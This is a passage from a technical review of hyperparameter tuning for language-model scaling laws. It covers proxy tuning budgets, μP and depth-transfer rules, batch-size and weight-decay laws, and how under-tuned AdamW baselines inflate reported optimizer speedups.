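K is the number of proxy sizes, u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms, u* is the logarithm of the target's size, and S is the sum of (u_j − ū)² over all the proxies. In the example with two proxies, where scale means compute, the weights are −2 and 3. Errors at either end of the range matter most, while a size near the middle has little influence.

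The appendix then minimizes the sum of the tuning errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, for a fixed amount of compute. At the best split, one more unit of compute would reduce this sum by the same amount at every size. The number of runs at size j is then

M_j = (2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j+2))

where c_j is the cost of one run and A_j is a constant that reflects how widely the losses spread around the best one. The constant λ is the same at every size, and the developer adjusts it until the runs use up the budget.

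For example, a developer might fit models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and forecast one with 268 million. Take a budget equal to 2,000 runs at the smallest size, about 3% of one 1-billion-parameter run. If γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones, and the losses spread equally widely at all four, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Cost of one run | Weight in the forecast | γ | Runs | Share of compute |
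|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | −1.1 | 2 | 259 | 13% |
| 8 million | 4 | −0.2 | 2 | 55 | 11% |
| 17 million | 16 | 0.7 | 1 | 22 | 18% |
| 34 million | 64 | 1.6 | 1 | 18 | 58% |

Most of the runs go to the smallest size and most of the compute to the largest. Splitting the same budget into about 24 runs at every size would roughly triple the total weighted error. The result depends on γ, which the developer has to guess in advance. If γ were 2 throughout, the best plan would be 136, 29, 27 and 21 runs.

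These numbers are too low for a wide search, because the formula applies only to trials that land in the simple region near the optimum. At 34 million parameters, the team treated the best 12% of fully trained configurations as being in that region, so getting 18 useful trials would take about 150 runs. Narrower ranges raise the share of useful trials, but they must still contain the best settings. Lourie and colleagues recommend sampling positive settings, such as the learning rate, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, between the limits a developer would choose for a grid search. If the best trial is at the edge of a range, the developer should widen the range and search again.

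The team has not yet tried this plan, which assumes the power law is exactly right. If the target is only one step beyond four equally spaced sizes, the second-smallest size has a weight of zero, so the formula gives it no runs, even though that size would still help show whether the losses follow a power law. The plan is also cautious because it adds up the errors as if they all shifted the forecast in the same direction. Poor tuning always raises the loss, so errors at the smallest and largest sizes partly cancel in the forecast.

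### Evidence that larger models are more sensitive

In an earlier study, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that sensitivity to the learning rate rises with model size. They measured sensitivity by training models at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and averaging how far the final losses lay above the best one. If a run diverged (its loss grew instead of falling), they capped its loss at the untrained model's loss.

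Adding layers raised sensitivity by this measure faster than widening them did. Sensitivity also rose with model size whether or not the models used qk-layernorm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates without this step. Adding it made sensitivity much lower at every size and allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train even at a learning rate of 0.3.

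The two studies measure different things. A model can have more good settings than another and still do worse on average, because its bad settings are disastrous. Imagine trying ten learning rates on two models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that reach the best loss | 1 | 3 |
| Rates that fall moderately short | 9, each by 0.3 | 5, each by 0.2 |
| Rates at which training diverges | 0 | 2, each 4.0 above the best loss |
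| Share of good rates | 10% | 30% |
| Average excess loss | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The large model is easier to tune by random search but more sensitive when measured by the average. *LayerRoPE* (2026) similarly distinguishes between how quickly the loss worsens as the learning rate moves away from its best value and how high the rate can go before training becomes unstable.

The training conditions also differed. Wortsman and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from more than 5,000 at 2.4 million parameters to about 11 at 1.2 billion. *Small-Scale Experiments* used 32 tokens per parameter at every size and found that sensitivity fell most when parameters and data grew together. The difference in tokens per parameter may explain part of the disagreement, but halving or doubling the number of steps made no meaningful difference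 in Wortsman and colleagues' study. They also varied only the learning rate, while *Small-Scale Experiments* varied seven settings at once.

Neither team computed the other's measure on its own runs, so it is still unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the training conditions. It is also unclear whether tuning keeps getting easier above 268 million parameters, or whether γ would fall similarly under scaling rules such as μP.

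The two findings are compatible, since a larger model may have a wider range of good settings but a lower learning rate at which training fails. Wortsman and colleagues showed that developers can use small runs to anticipate such a failure. In models without qk-layernorm, they tracked the largest attention score, which helps determine how much one token influences another. Every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to this score across model sizes and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged.

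Some settings matter only at large scale. AdamW, the optimizer in both studies, divides each update by a measure of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, usually 10^-8. Gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow. In a run with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, the gradients became about as small as the constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10^-15 improved the loss. A search on small models would probably have shown that the constant made little difference, leaving the largest runs under-tuned.

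### Sweeping the learning rate or fixing it

Li and colleagues advise against sweeping the learning rate separately for each run, which also seems to conflict with the case for thorough tuning. Their advice comes from an experiment on their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested learning rates spaced at most a factor of two apart, and the best rate was 0.004 for the smallest models and 0.001 for the largest. They then fitted one law to the best run at each size and token count, one to all the runs together, and one to the runs at each of three fixed rates (0.001, 0.002 and 0.004).

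The resulting laws differed widely. The fixed rate of 0.001 gave the smallest fitting error, and the fixed rate of 0.004 came closest to the published Chinchilla law. Fitting to every run gave nearly the same law as fitting to only the best ones. Li and colleagues suggested that the true best rate lay between the values they tested, at a different distance in each case, which would add noise to the losses from the sweep. They lacked the compute to test this fully.

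A small fitting error is weak evidence that a scaling law is accurate. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the smallest models train at a quarter of their best rate and the largest at exactly their best. If this gap shrinks smoothly as models grow, the losses still follow a smooth curve, but its slope is too steep. Testing the laws' forecasts on larger models could have revealed such a bias, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

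Newer work weakens the explanation based on gaps between learning rates. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fitted parabolas to subsets of runs at eight learning rates and compared them with a fit to all eight. With five rates, the estimated best rate was off by up to 4.1%, but in that worst case the estimated lowest loss was off by only about 0.04%, or 0.001. Even with three rates, the error in the loss was at most 0.14%. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in the rate hardly affects it. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also found a stable plateau around the best learning rate and batch size in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. However, these results are limited evidence about the smallest models that Li and colleagues trained, which may be more sensitive.

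The settings Li and colleagues did not tune could be a larger source of noise. Every model used a batch of about a million tokens and a warmup of 50 steps. The shortest runs of the 12-million-parameter model lasted 100 steps, so warmup took up half of each run. Porian and colleagues had found that small models do better with much smaller batches. If the batch size is wrong by a different amount at each model size, even the best learning rate cannot make the runs equally well tuned. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models either.

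The two studies do agree that a limited search can add noise. With only 16 random configurations per size, the search in *Small-Scale Experiments* was also too noisy to give a reliable law. A developer who cannot run a thorough search may therefore do better with a fixed rule that sets the learning rate and batch size according to model size. But such a rule can hide a consistent bias, so the developer needs to test it on a larger model left out of the fit.

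When a developer does sweep, fitting a curve to the results uses more of the data than picking the best run. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) fits a curved surface to the loss as a function of learning rate and batch size in models below 59 million parameters. It uses the lowest point of the surface if that point lies inside the tested range, and otherwise the best run. *Dobb* (2026), a study of a new optimizer, fits a parabola at each model size and assumes that all the parabolas have the same curvature. This needs less data, but it would hide any change in sensitivity with size.

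The same study trained a 62-million-parameter model twice at each of five learning rates, using different random seeds. The losses varied by about 0.003 from run to run, so smaller differences between two settings mean little without repeated runs. This variation also makes the best configuration in a large search look slightly better than it is, because its low loss is partly due to luck. The bias is larger when developers try more configurations, which they usually do at the smallest model sizes. Retraining the best few configurations with new seeds and using the average loss of each removes most of the bias.

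## Setting hyperparameters for models too large to tune

Developers can usually train the target model only once, so they must set its learning rate, batch size and weight decay using a rule chosen in advance. If the rule is bad, the model's loss will be higher than the scaling law predicts, even if the law is accurate for well-tuned models. The final loss alone does not show whether the law or the settings caused the error.

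*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with settings found on a 40-million-parameter proxy. It reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a second run with OpenAI's original settings. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and in how attention handled word positions, which may explain some of the gap. In the paper's translation experiments, copying settings unchanged from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge.

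Some rules, of which μP is the best known, rescale a model's initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay the same as the model grows. Developers also measure the best settings at several small sizes and fit a power law to them.

### Why the learning rate should fall with width

A hidden layer of width n takes n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of them. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1.

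1. At the start of training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the output near 1 at any width.
2. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. Each update therefore changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whether the gradient was large or small.
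3. These changes are not random. The gradient for each weight contains the input that the weight multiplies, and inputs in the next batch resemble those in the last. The n changes therefore tend to push the output in the same direction, and their sum grows as n.
4. One update thus moves the output by an amount proportional to ηn. To keep that amount the same at every width, η must fall as 1/n.

From width 256 to width 4,096, n grows 16 times:

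| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same learning rate | Width 4,096, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in hidden layers | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Typical initial weight | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Change in an output after one update, if all terms align | 0.26 | 4.1 | 0.26 |

In the middle column, a single update moves the output by four times its original size.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would not work, because the embedding does not sum over the width and its learning rate should stay at 0.001. At a sixteenth of that, it would hardly learn. μP also divides the model's output scores by 16 in this example, and divides attention scores by the size of each attention head instead of by its square root. In a guide to μP, the research group EleutherAI points out that developers who tuned by hand had already arrived at learning rates that fall roughly as 1/width. Chinchilla,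 for example, is half as wide as Gopher and had 2.5 times the learning rate.

The GPT-3 test covered exactly this change in width. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run, and the resulting model performed about as well as OpenAI's published 13-billion-parameter model. But the proxy kept all 32 of the target's layers, so its aspect ratio was 8, compared with 128 for the target. This difference in shape makes the proxy unsuitable for fitting the scaling law, although it is useful for tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that transfer requires a minimum proxy size and training length, such as a width of 256, 4 layers and 5,000 updates. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), transfer also depends on warmup, which the theory leaves out.

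Weight decay needs its own correction. AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. When μP divides η by 16, the weights also shrink 16 times more slowly unless the developer multiplies λ by 16. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well only when μP's changes to the learning rate did not affect the shrinkage per update.

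### Extending the rule to depth

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, h, so a target that is deeper than its proxy has more layers changing h at every update. Depth rules shrink each contribution:

h ← h + L^(−α) × F(h)

F(h) is the layer's output and L is the depth relative to the proxy. Dey and colleagues compared α = 0.5 with α = 1, the value used in CompleteP. Going from 2 to 128 layers makes L = 64, so CompleteP multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/64 and leaves the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged. With α = 0.5, the contribution and the learning rate are both multiplied by 1/8. In either case, the 128 layers together change h by about as much as the proxy's 2 layers did.

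Only CompleteP kept the best learning rate steady from 2 to 128 layers. The likely reason is that layers contain products of weights. An update changes a product w₁w₂ by

w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂

The last term's share of the change is proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 0.5, that share is one eighth as large in the 128-layer model as in the shallow proxy, so the two models learn differently and the deeper one may need different hyperparameters. With α = 1, the share does not depend on depth.

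For models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP at the best shape and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The version with α = 0.5 needed about a fifth more compute than μP, so a partial correction for depth can be worse than none. If the proxies and target differ in depth, a width-only rule may leave the target badly tuned even when the proxies are well tuned, which makes a forecast too optimistic. When Dey and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter with well-chosen batch sizes and weight decay, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still did best.

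### Longer training needs a lower learning rate

The arguments for transferring hyperparameters across width and depth assume a fixed amount of training, but target runs use far more tokens than proxies. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) found that the best learning rate fell steadily as training got longer, at every model size tested.

How fast the learning rate should fall as training gets longer is less certain. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) scales it as one over the square root of the number of updates, at a fixed batch size. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that exponent of 1/2 too large and used 1/3, noting that no well-tested theory predicts the right value. For a target with 100 times the proxy's tokens, the first rule divides the learning rate by 10 and the second by 4.6.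 A developer who has swept the learning rate only in short runs cannot tell which rule is right.

### Power laws for batch size and weight decay

DeepSeek published an influential fitted rule in 2024, which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, quote as

best batch size = 0.292 × C^0.3271 tokens

In the worked example, it gives about 240,000 tokens for the proxy (1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs) and about 4.9 million for the target (1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs).

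Such a rule gives the same settings to a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time if their C is equal. Bergsma and colleagues fitted laws to hundreds of runs at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter and found that the best batch size depends on D, not N. *Predictable Scale*, whose fitted rule is known as Step Law, also found that batch size depends mainly on D, while the best learning rate depends on both N and D. DeepSeek's rule can still work when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, because D then rises with C.

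The batch size does not have to be exact. In a 610-million-parameter model, the best batch was 252 sequences, with a loss of 2.563. Halving or doubling it raised the loss by at most 0.01, while a batch of 8,064 sequences raised it to 2.923. Developers often accept a batch above the best size because it means fewer updates and a shorter run. The number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is approximately

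D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where D_min is the number needed with very small batches, B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B = B_crit, training takes twice as many tokens as the minimum, and larger batches save little further time. B_crit also grows with D, so a long run can use more chips in parallel.

For weight decay, Bergsma and colleagues use a quantity called the AdamW timescale:

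τ = B/(ηλD)

Because AdamW keeps shrinking old contributions to the weights, the final weights are roughly an average over recent updates. τ is the length of that average as a fraction of the whole run. The best τ stayed nearly constant as batch size changed and fell as (D/N)^(−0.5). A developer can find it on a proxy and then solve for the target's weight decay:

λ = B/(ηDτ)

Suppose a target has 100 times the parameters and tokens of its proxy, and 10 times the batch size. At a fixed aspect ratio, the target is 4.6 times wider, so μP divides η by 4.6. The ratio of tokens to parameters is unchanged, so τ stays the same and λ falls from 0.1 to 0.046. If the same target were trained on four times as many tokens without changing its batch size, τ would halve and λ would fall further, to 0.023.

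The law for τ held for runs left out of the fit, including a 3.3-billion-parameter model that used 1,000 times as much compute as a small model at a similar ratio. Tuning weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, but the improvement was small, at most 0.005 for moderate batches.

The law also explains why published learning-rate rules can look inconsistent. If λ is fixed, the best learning rate must be proportional to B/√(ND). For a fixed model size, it falls as one over the square root of D if the batch size is also fixed, as in the steeper rule above, but stays constant if the batch size grows as the square root of D. Anyone using a published rule therefore needs to know how its developers set the batch size and weight decay. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues for transferring an effective learning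 rate, set jointly by the learning rate and weight decay.

### A loss law that includes batch size

Separate rules for each hyperparameter can interact in ways that are hard to predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) instead predicts the loss from model size N, batch size B and the number of updates K. The Chinchilla formula uses only model size and total tokens, so it predicts the same loss for 1,000 updates of a million tokens as for 10,000 updates of 100,000 tokens.

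Their formula treats training as a descent into a bowl-shaped valley with many directions, ranked by importance. A model with N parameters can move along only the first N. The loss is the sum of four parts:

- the irreducible loss, E
- the error in directions beyond N, which only a larger model can remove
- the error left in the first N directions after K updates
- noise from estimating gradients on small batches, which is proportional to 1/B

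For direction n, the third part is

(P/n^p) × (1 − γQ/n^q)^(2K)

where γ is the step size and P, p, Q and q are constants. Each update removes a fixed share of the remaining error, and that share is smaller in the less important directions. This is why progress slows as training continues. A further correction allows for normalization layers, which matter most when batches are small.

Li and Maddison fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^16 FLOPs and tested it on runs of up to 6 × 10^19, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. On held-out IsoFLOP curves, its error was 2.5 on their scale, compared with 9.0 for the Chinchilla formula. When they varied batch size, its error was 5.6, compared with 9.8 for Chinchilla. The Chinchilla formula fitted the small runs better but predicted the large ones worse, so the new formula's extra constants had not simply overfitted the data. For extrapolations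 of up to about 20 times the compute, the two formulas were about equally accurate.

A developer can use the formula to look for the best combination of N, B and K under limits on both compute and time, but it does not give the learning rate. Every run in the main experiment started from a rate of 0.001, whatever the model size, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from how well that rate suited each model. Changing the starting rate also affected the formula's predictions more than the losses of real models, and Li and Maddison leave open how the rate should scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a simpler law with separate terms for updates and batch size. In the main version of that law, the best batch size again does not depend on N.

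### Where the rules failed at larger scale

The most direct recent comparison of the two families went against μP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They swept seven learning rates on models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, trained each on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated the losses to longer runs. The fitted rule was

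best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

The μP settings came from tuning a 2-billion-parameter proxy. Each rule then set the hyperparameters for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rule gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. After a final decay phase, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rule and 42.2% with μP. On a Chinese equivalent, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rule and 40.6% with μP.

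Zhou and colleagues attribute the result partly to qk-layernorm, a normalization step that Wortsman and colleagues had found to stabilize large models. With qk-layernorm, attention scores did not grow with width, even without μP. When Zhou and colleagues left it out of the calculation, the scores grew again. Tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the model also brought no significant gain, which removes one of the main reasons for using μP.

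However, the experiment compared two complete recipes, and the μP recipe combined μP's width rule with rules for depth, training length and weight decay. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, weight decay changed in proportion to the learning rate, but keeping the shrinkage per update constant requires changing it in inverse proportion. This may have put μP at a disadvantage. They tested only mixture-of-experts models and held the learning rate constant for most of training, so the result may not apply to other architectures or schedules.

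Fitted rules can depend heavily on how the fit is done. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes fits to models with about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters. The result depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss and on the formula chosen. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the fit gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while a rule published for another model, Laguna, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule. Both models used Muon, a newer optimizer that needs its own transfer rules.

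*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the usual formula for the critical batch size does not hold under a constant learning rate. The suitable batch size grew as the loss fell, which is a reason to increase it during training.

### Testing a rule before the target run

Mistakes in implementing μP are common, so the first test should check the code. EleutherAI recommends training models of several widths for ten updates and recording the average size of each layer's outputs. If these averages grow with width, one of the changes μP requires is missing from the code. Another test that needs little compute is to train models of increasing width with the same settings. Under μP, the wider model should have an equal or lower loss throughout training, apart from noise.

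The next step is to sweep the learning rate at two or three widths, with rates a factor of two apart and at least two random seeds. EleutherAI's example uses two-layer models, four widths and only 33 million tokens. Under μP, the best base rate, meaning the rate before μP divides it by width, should be the same at every width. If it falls from 0.004 at width 256 to 0.003 at width 1,024, the same trend would take it to about 0.00225 at width 4,096, and the developer should correct for that or find the cause. Repeating the sweep at one width with four times as many tokens shows how the best rate changes with training length. If the target model will be deeper than the proxies, one sweep should vary depth too.

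Finally, the developer should test the complete rule at an intermediate size, using the target's ratio of tokens to parameters. For a 10-billion-parameter target trained on 200 billion tokens, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1% of the target's compute. Three runs, at half the predicted learning rate, the predicted rate and twice that rate, would take 3%. If their losses were 2.590, 2.580 and 2.586, a parabola through them would put the best rate only 9% above the prediction, and using the predicted rate would raise the loss by about 0.0001. If the lowest loss came at either end of the sweep, the developer should extend the sweep and refit the rule before starting the target run.

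## Comparing a new method with a baseline

Developers who use proxies to choose between methods compare a new method with their existing one, called the baseline. Researchers usually report the result as a speedup, which is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute or data needed to reach the baseline's loss. Speedups are easy to overstate because a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute.

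Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). A small percentage change in loss then corresponds to a percentage change in compute that is 1/0.05 = 20 times as large, so a 2% gap is worth about 40% of compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, use this first-order estimate to explain why tuning matters so much. The exact calculation is

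(1/0.98)^20 ≈ 1.50

so the baseline would need about 50% more compute to catch up. If a badly chosen learning rate leaves the baseline 2% above its best loss, a new method that is no better than a well-tuned baseline will still appear to be 1.5 times faster.

The exponent of 0.05 is only an approximation, because loss flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss. The same percentage gap in loss therefore corresponds to a larger proportional increase in compute for a larger model. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter, lowering the loss by 2% takes about 30% more compute for a 100-million-parameter model and nearly twice the compute for a 10-billion-parameter one. Researchers should convert a loss gap to compute using the baseline's fitted curve near the loss being compared.

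### How much of the gain came from weak baselines

Many papers have proposed replacements for AdamW, with claimed speedups of 1.4× to 2×. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) checked these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion non-embedding parameters. They trained the models at 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

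Several of the earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Retuning only this rate sped up AdamW by up to 2× on a 100-million-parameter model, as much as the new optimizers were supposed to offer. In the new study's sweep at 130 million parameters, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times the copied value.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent:

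1. Start from settings close to those that the optimizer's inventors published.
2. Hold all the settings but one fixed, and try every value of that one on a grid.
3. Keep the new value if it lowers the loss by more than 0.003.
4. Go on to the next setting, and repeat until no single change helps by that much.

The AdamW search covered the learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size, β1, β2, the small constant in the denominator and the limit on gradient size. In one search on a 300-million-parameter model, the loss started at 3.298. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch to 128 sequences lowered it to 3.263.

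These two changes lowered the loss by 0.035, almost as much as Muon's final advantage of 0.040 over the tuned AdamW at this size. If the researchers had kept AdamW's starting settings, Muon's speedup would have looked like about 1.65× instead of 1.3×, assuming the tuning error stayed the same in longer runs.

Coordinate descent can still miss the best settings. If a smaller batch helps only with a lower learning rate, changing one setting at a time will not find the improvement. It also takes many runs, so Wen and colleagues tuned every setting in only six combinations of model size and data. In six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four of these and Muon had one, the learning rate. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the settings from formulas fitted to all twelve combinations. A full sweep of AdamW at that size reached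 a loss within 0.003 of that from the predicted settings, but they did not check Muon this way.

### What remained after tuning

To calculate a speedup, the team fitted AdamW's loss against training tokens at each model size. They solved for the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, then divided this by the number the new optimizer had used. No speedup exceeded 1.4×.

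Matrix-based optimizers gave the best results. They treat each layer's weights as a matrix, whereas AdamW rescales every parameter separately. Muon averages recent gradients and rescales the result so that its independent directions have about the same strength. Shampoo keeps running statistics on how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together, and uses them to even out the update. SOAP uses the same statistics to rotate the gradient, then applies Adam in the rotated coordinates. Kron is also matrix-based.

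These optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters. The differences in loss behind that figure were small:

| Parameters | Data, relative to Chinchilla | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1× | 3.529 | 3.464 | 1.8% |
| 130 million | 8× | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.7% |
| 300 million | 1× | 3.264 | 3.224 | 1.2% |
| 300 million | 8× | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.4% |
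| 520 million | 1× | 3.110 | 3.073 | 1.2% |
| 520 million | 8× | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.4% |

As training data increased, the loss gap between AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers narrowed, but the speedups of the matrix-based optimizers generally rose. AdamW's loss curve is flatter in long runs, so AdamW needs proportionally more extra tokens to close even a small gap. Muon was best at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 8 times.

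At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP over AdamW had fallen to about 1.1×. Wen and colleagues then fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon and forecast that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). The Muon fit also has a higher irreducible loss, 1.81 against 1.73, although both optimizers trained on the same text. The constants are probably poorly determined, so the forecast is weak evidence that Muon's advantage disappears.

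### Why only finished runs count

Comparing methods by their losses partway through training can rank them incorrectly. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times during learning rate decay. Suppose optimizer A has a loss of 3.10 just before the decay and optimizer B has 3.12. If the decay lowers A's loss by 0.08 and B's by 0.12, B finishes ahead, with 3.00 against 3.02.

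A likely reason is that a high learning rate makes the parameters jump around a good solution without settling into it. This raises the loss until the learning rate falls, by more for some optimizers and settings than for others. So an optimizer that makes faster underlying progress but has noisier updates can look worse until the last part of the run.

Differences in weight decay can make a comparison misleading in a similar way. Wen and colleagues show a case where changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first and then level off sooner. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, saw the same trade-off across separate runs of different lengths, where raising AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the final loss in every run except the longest. Someone testing a new optimizer in short runs might credit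 it with a gain that came from stronger weight decay.

How far the learning rate falls also matters. Many developers stop at 10% of the peak, but Semenov and colleagues got clearly lower losses by decaying it to 1% or less. They then revisited an earlier comparison in which SOAP had beaten AdamW, using a 583-million-parameter model. With the learning rate decayed further, a weight decay of 0.1 and no extra penalty on the size of the output scores, AdamW beat SOAP.

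### Scaling rules that keep the gain

Qiu and colleagues attribute the shrinking speedups to poor scaling of the new optimizers' hyperparameters. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models with up to 1.4 billion. All the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

They derived the learning-rate rules from μP. For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the rules for two of the optimizers are

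AdamW: learning rate ∝ 1/d_in

Muon: learning rate ∝ √(d_out/d_in)

AdamW's learning rate follows the usual 1/width rule. Muon's learning rate stays the same in hidden layers, where both dimensions grow with width, because Muon already controls the overall strength of its update. The Shampoo version in the main experiments rescales its update to the size of Adam's, so its learning rate also follows the 1/width rule.

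For weight decay, the rule is that the shrinkage per update, ηλ, should fall as 1/width. The same λ therefore has different effects in the two optimizers. Going from a width of 512 to 1,536 should cut ηλ to a third:

| | Learning rate, η | Weight-decay setting, λ | Shrinkage per update, ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, λ unchanged | one third | same | one third, as required |
| Muon, λ unchanged | same | same | same, three times too strong |
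| Muon, λ corrected | same | one third | one third, as required |

A developer who keeps λ fixed in both optimizers as the models grow therefore happens to scale AdamW correctly, but gives Muon increasingly excessive weight decay. Muon's measured advantage would then shrink with model size, even if a well-tuned Muon kept its advantage.

When the team applied both rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo had speedups of about 1.4× over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the learning rate and weight decay unscaled, the speedups fell rapidly with size. Correcting only one setting was better, but the speedups still shrank. Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1× when they scaled both of its settings as 1/width, which works well for AdamW.

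The team tested the rules by halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay at the larger sizes. None of these changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is about how much the loss varies between identical runs. But the best learning rate fell slowly as the models grew, so the rules could fail at larger scales.

These speedups also correspond to small differences in loss. On the smallest model, AdamW reached a loss of 3.236 and Muon 3.178. With an exponent of 0.05, the formula converts this 1.8% gap to 1.44 times the compute, close to the reported speedup.

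### What the two studies disagree on

Neither study supports a general twofold gain over a well-tuned AdamW. Both report nearly the same gain for small models, but they differ on whether it lasts as models grow.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model shapes | 32 layers, widths of 512 to 1,536 | The same |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Batch size | Tuned, at least 0.4 million tokens | 0.12 million tokens |
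| Settings for the largest models | Formulas fitted to tuned runs | μP and 1/width weight decay |
| Check on the largest Muon model | None by full sweep | Halved and doubled settings |
| Speedup measured in | Tokens, at a fixed model size | Compute, across model sizes |
| Matrix-based speedup, smallest models | 1.3× to 1.4× | About 1.4× |
| Matrix-based speedup, largest models | About 1.1× | About 1.4× |

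The largest models in both studies have the same width and depth. One team counts 1.2 billion parameters and the other, which includes embeddings, counts 1.4 billion.

According to the published AdamW fit, speedups of 1.1× and 1.4× at this size differ by only about 0.022 in loss at the Chinchilla ratio and 0.012 at 8 times that ratio. Halving AdamW's learning rate from its best value raised the loss of the 130-million-parameter model by 0.021. A tuning error of similar size in the largest Muon model could therefore explain the whole disagreement, though nobody has shown that the model was mistuned.

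Muon's weight decay is the most obvious setting to check. Wen and colleagues stopped retuning a setting if a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in each of the first six combinations, and Muon's weight decay passed this test. That tolerance is tight for small models, but at 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, a loss difference of 0.0064 is equivalent to about 13% of the training tokens, which is more than the speedup.

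The choice of how to measure speedup probably matters less. Near the compute-optimal ratio, a small improvement in loss takes about the same extra compute whether that compute goes into more tokens alone or into a larger model as well. At the largest size, Muon's loss was lower than any that AdamW had reached, so Qiu and colleagues extrapolated AdamW's curve as a straight line on logarithmic axes. If that curve is already flattening, the straight line slightly underestimates the speedup.

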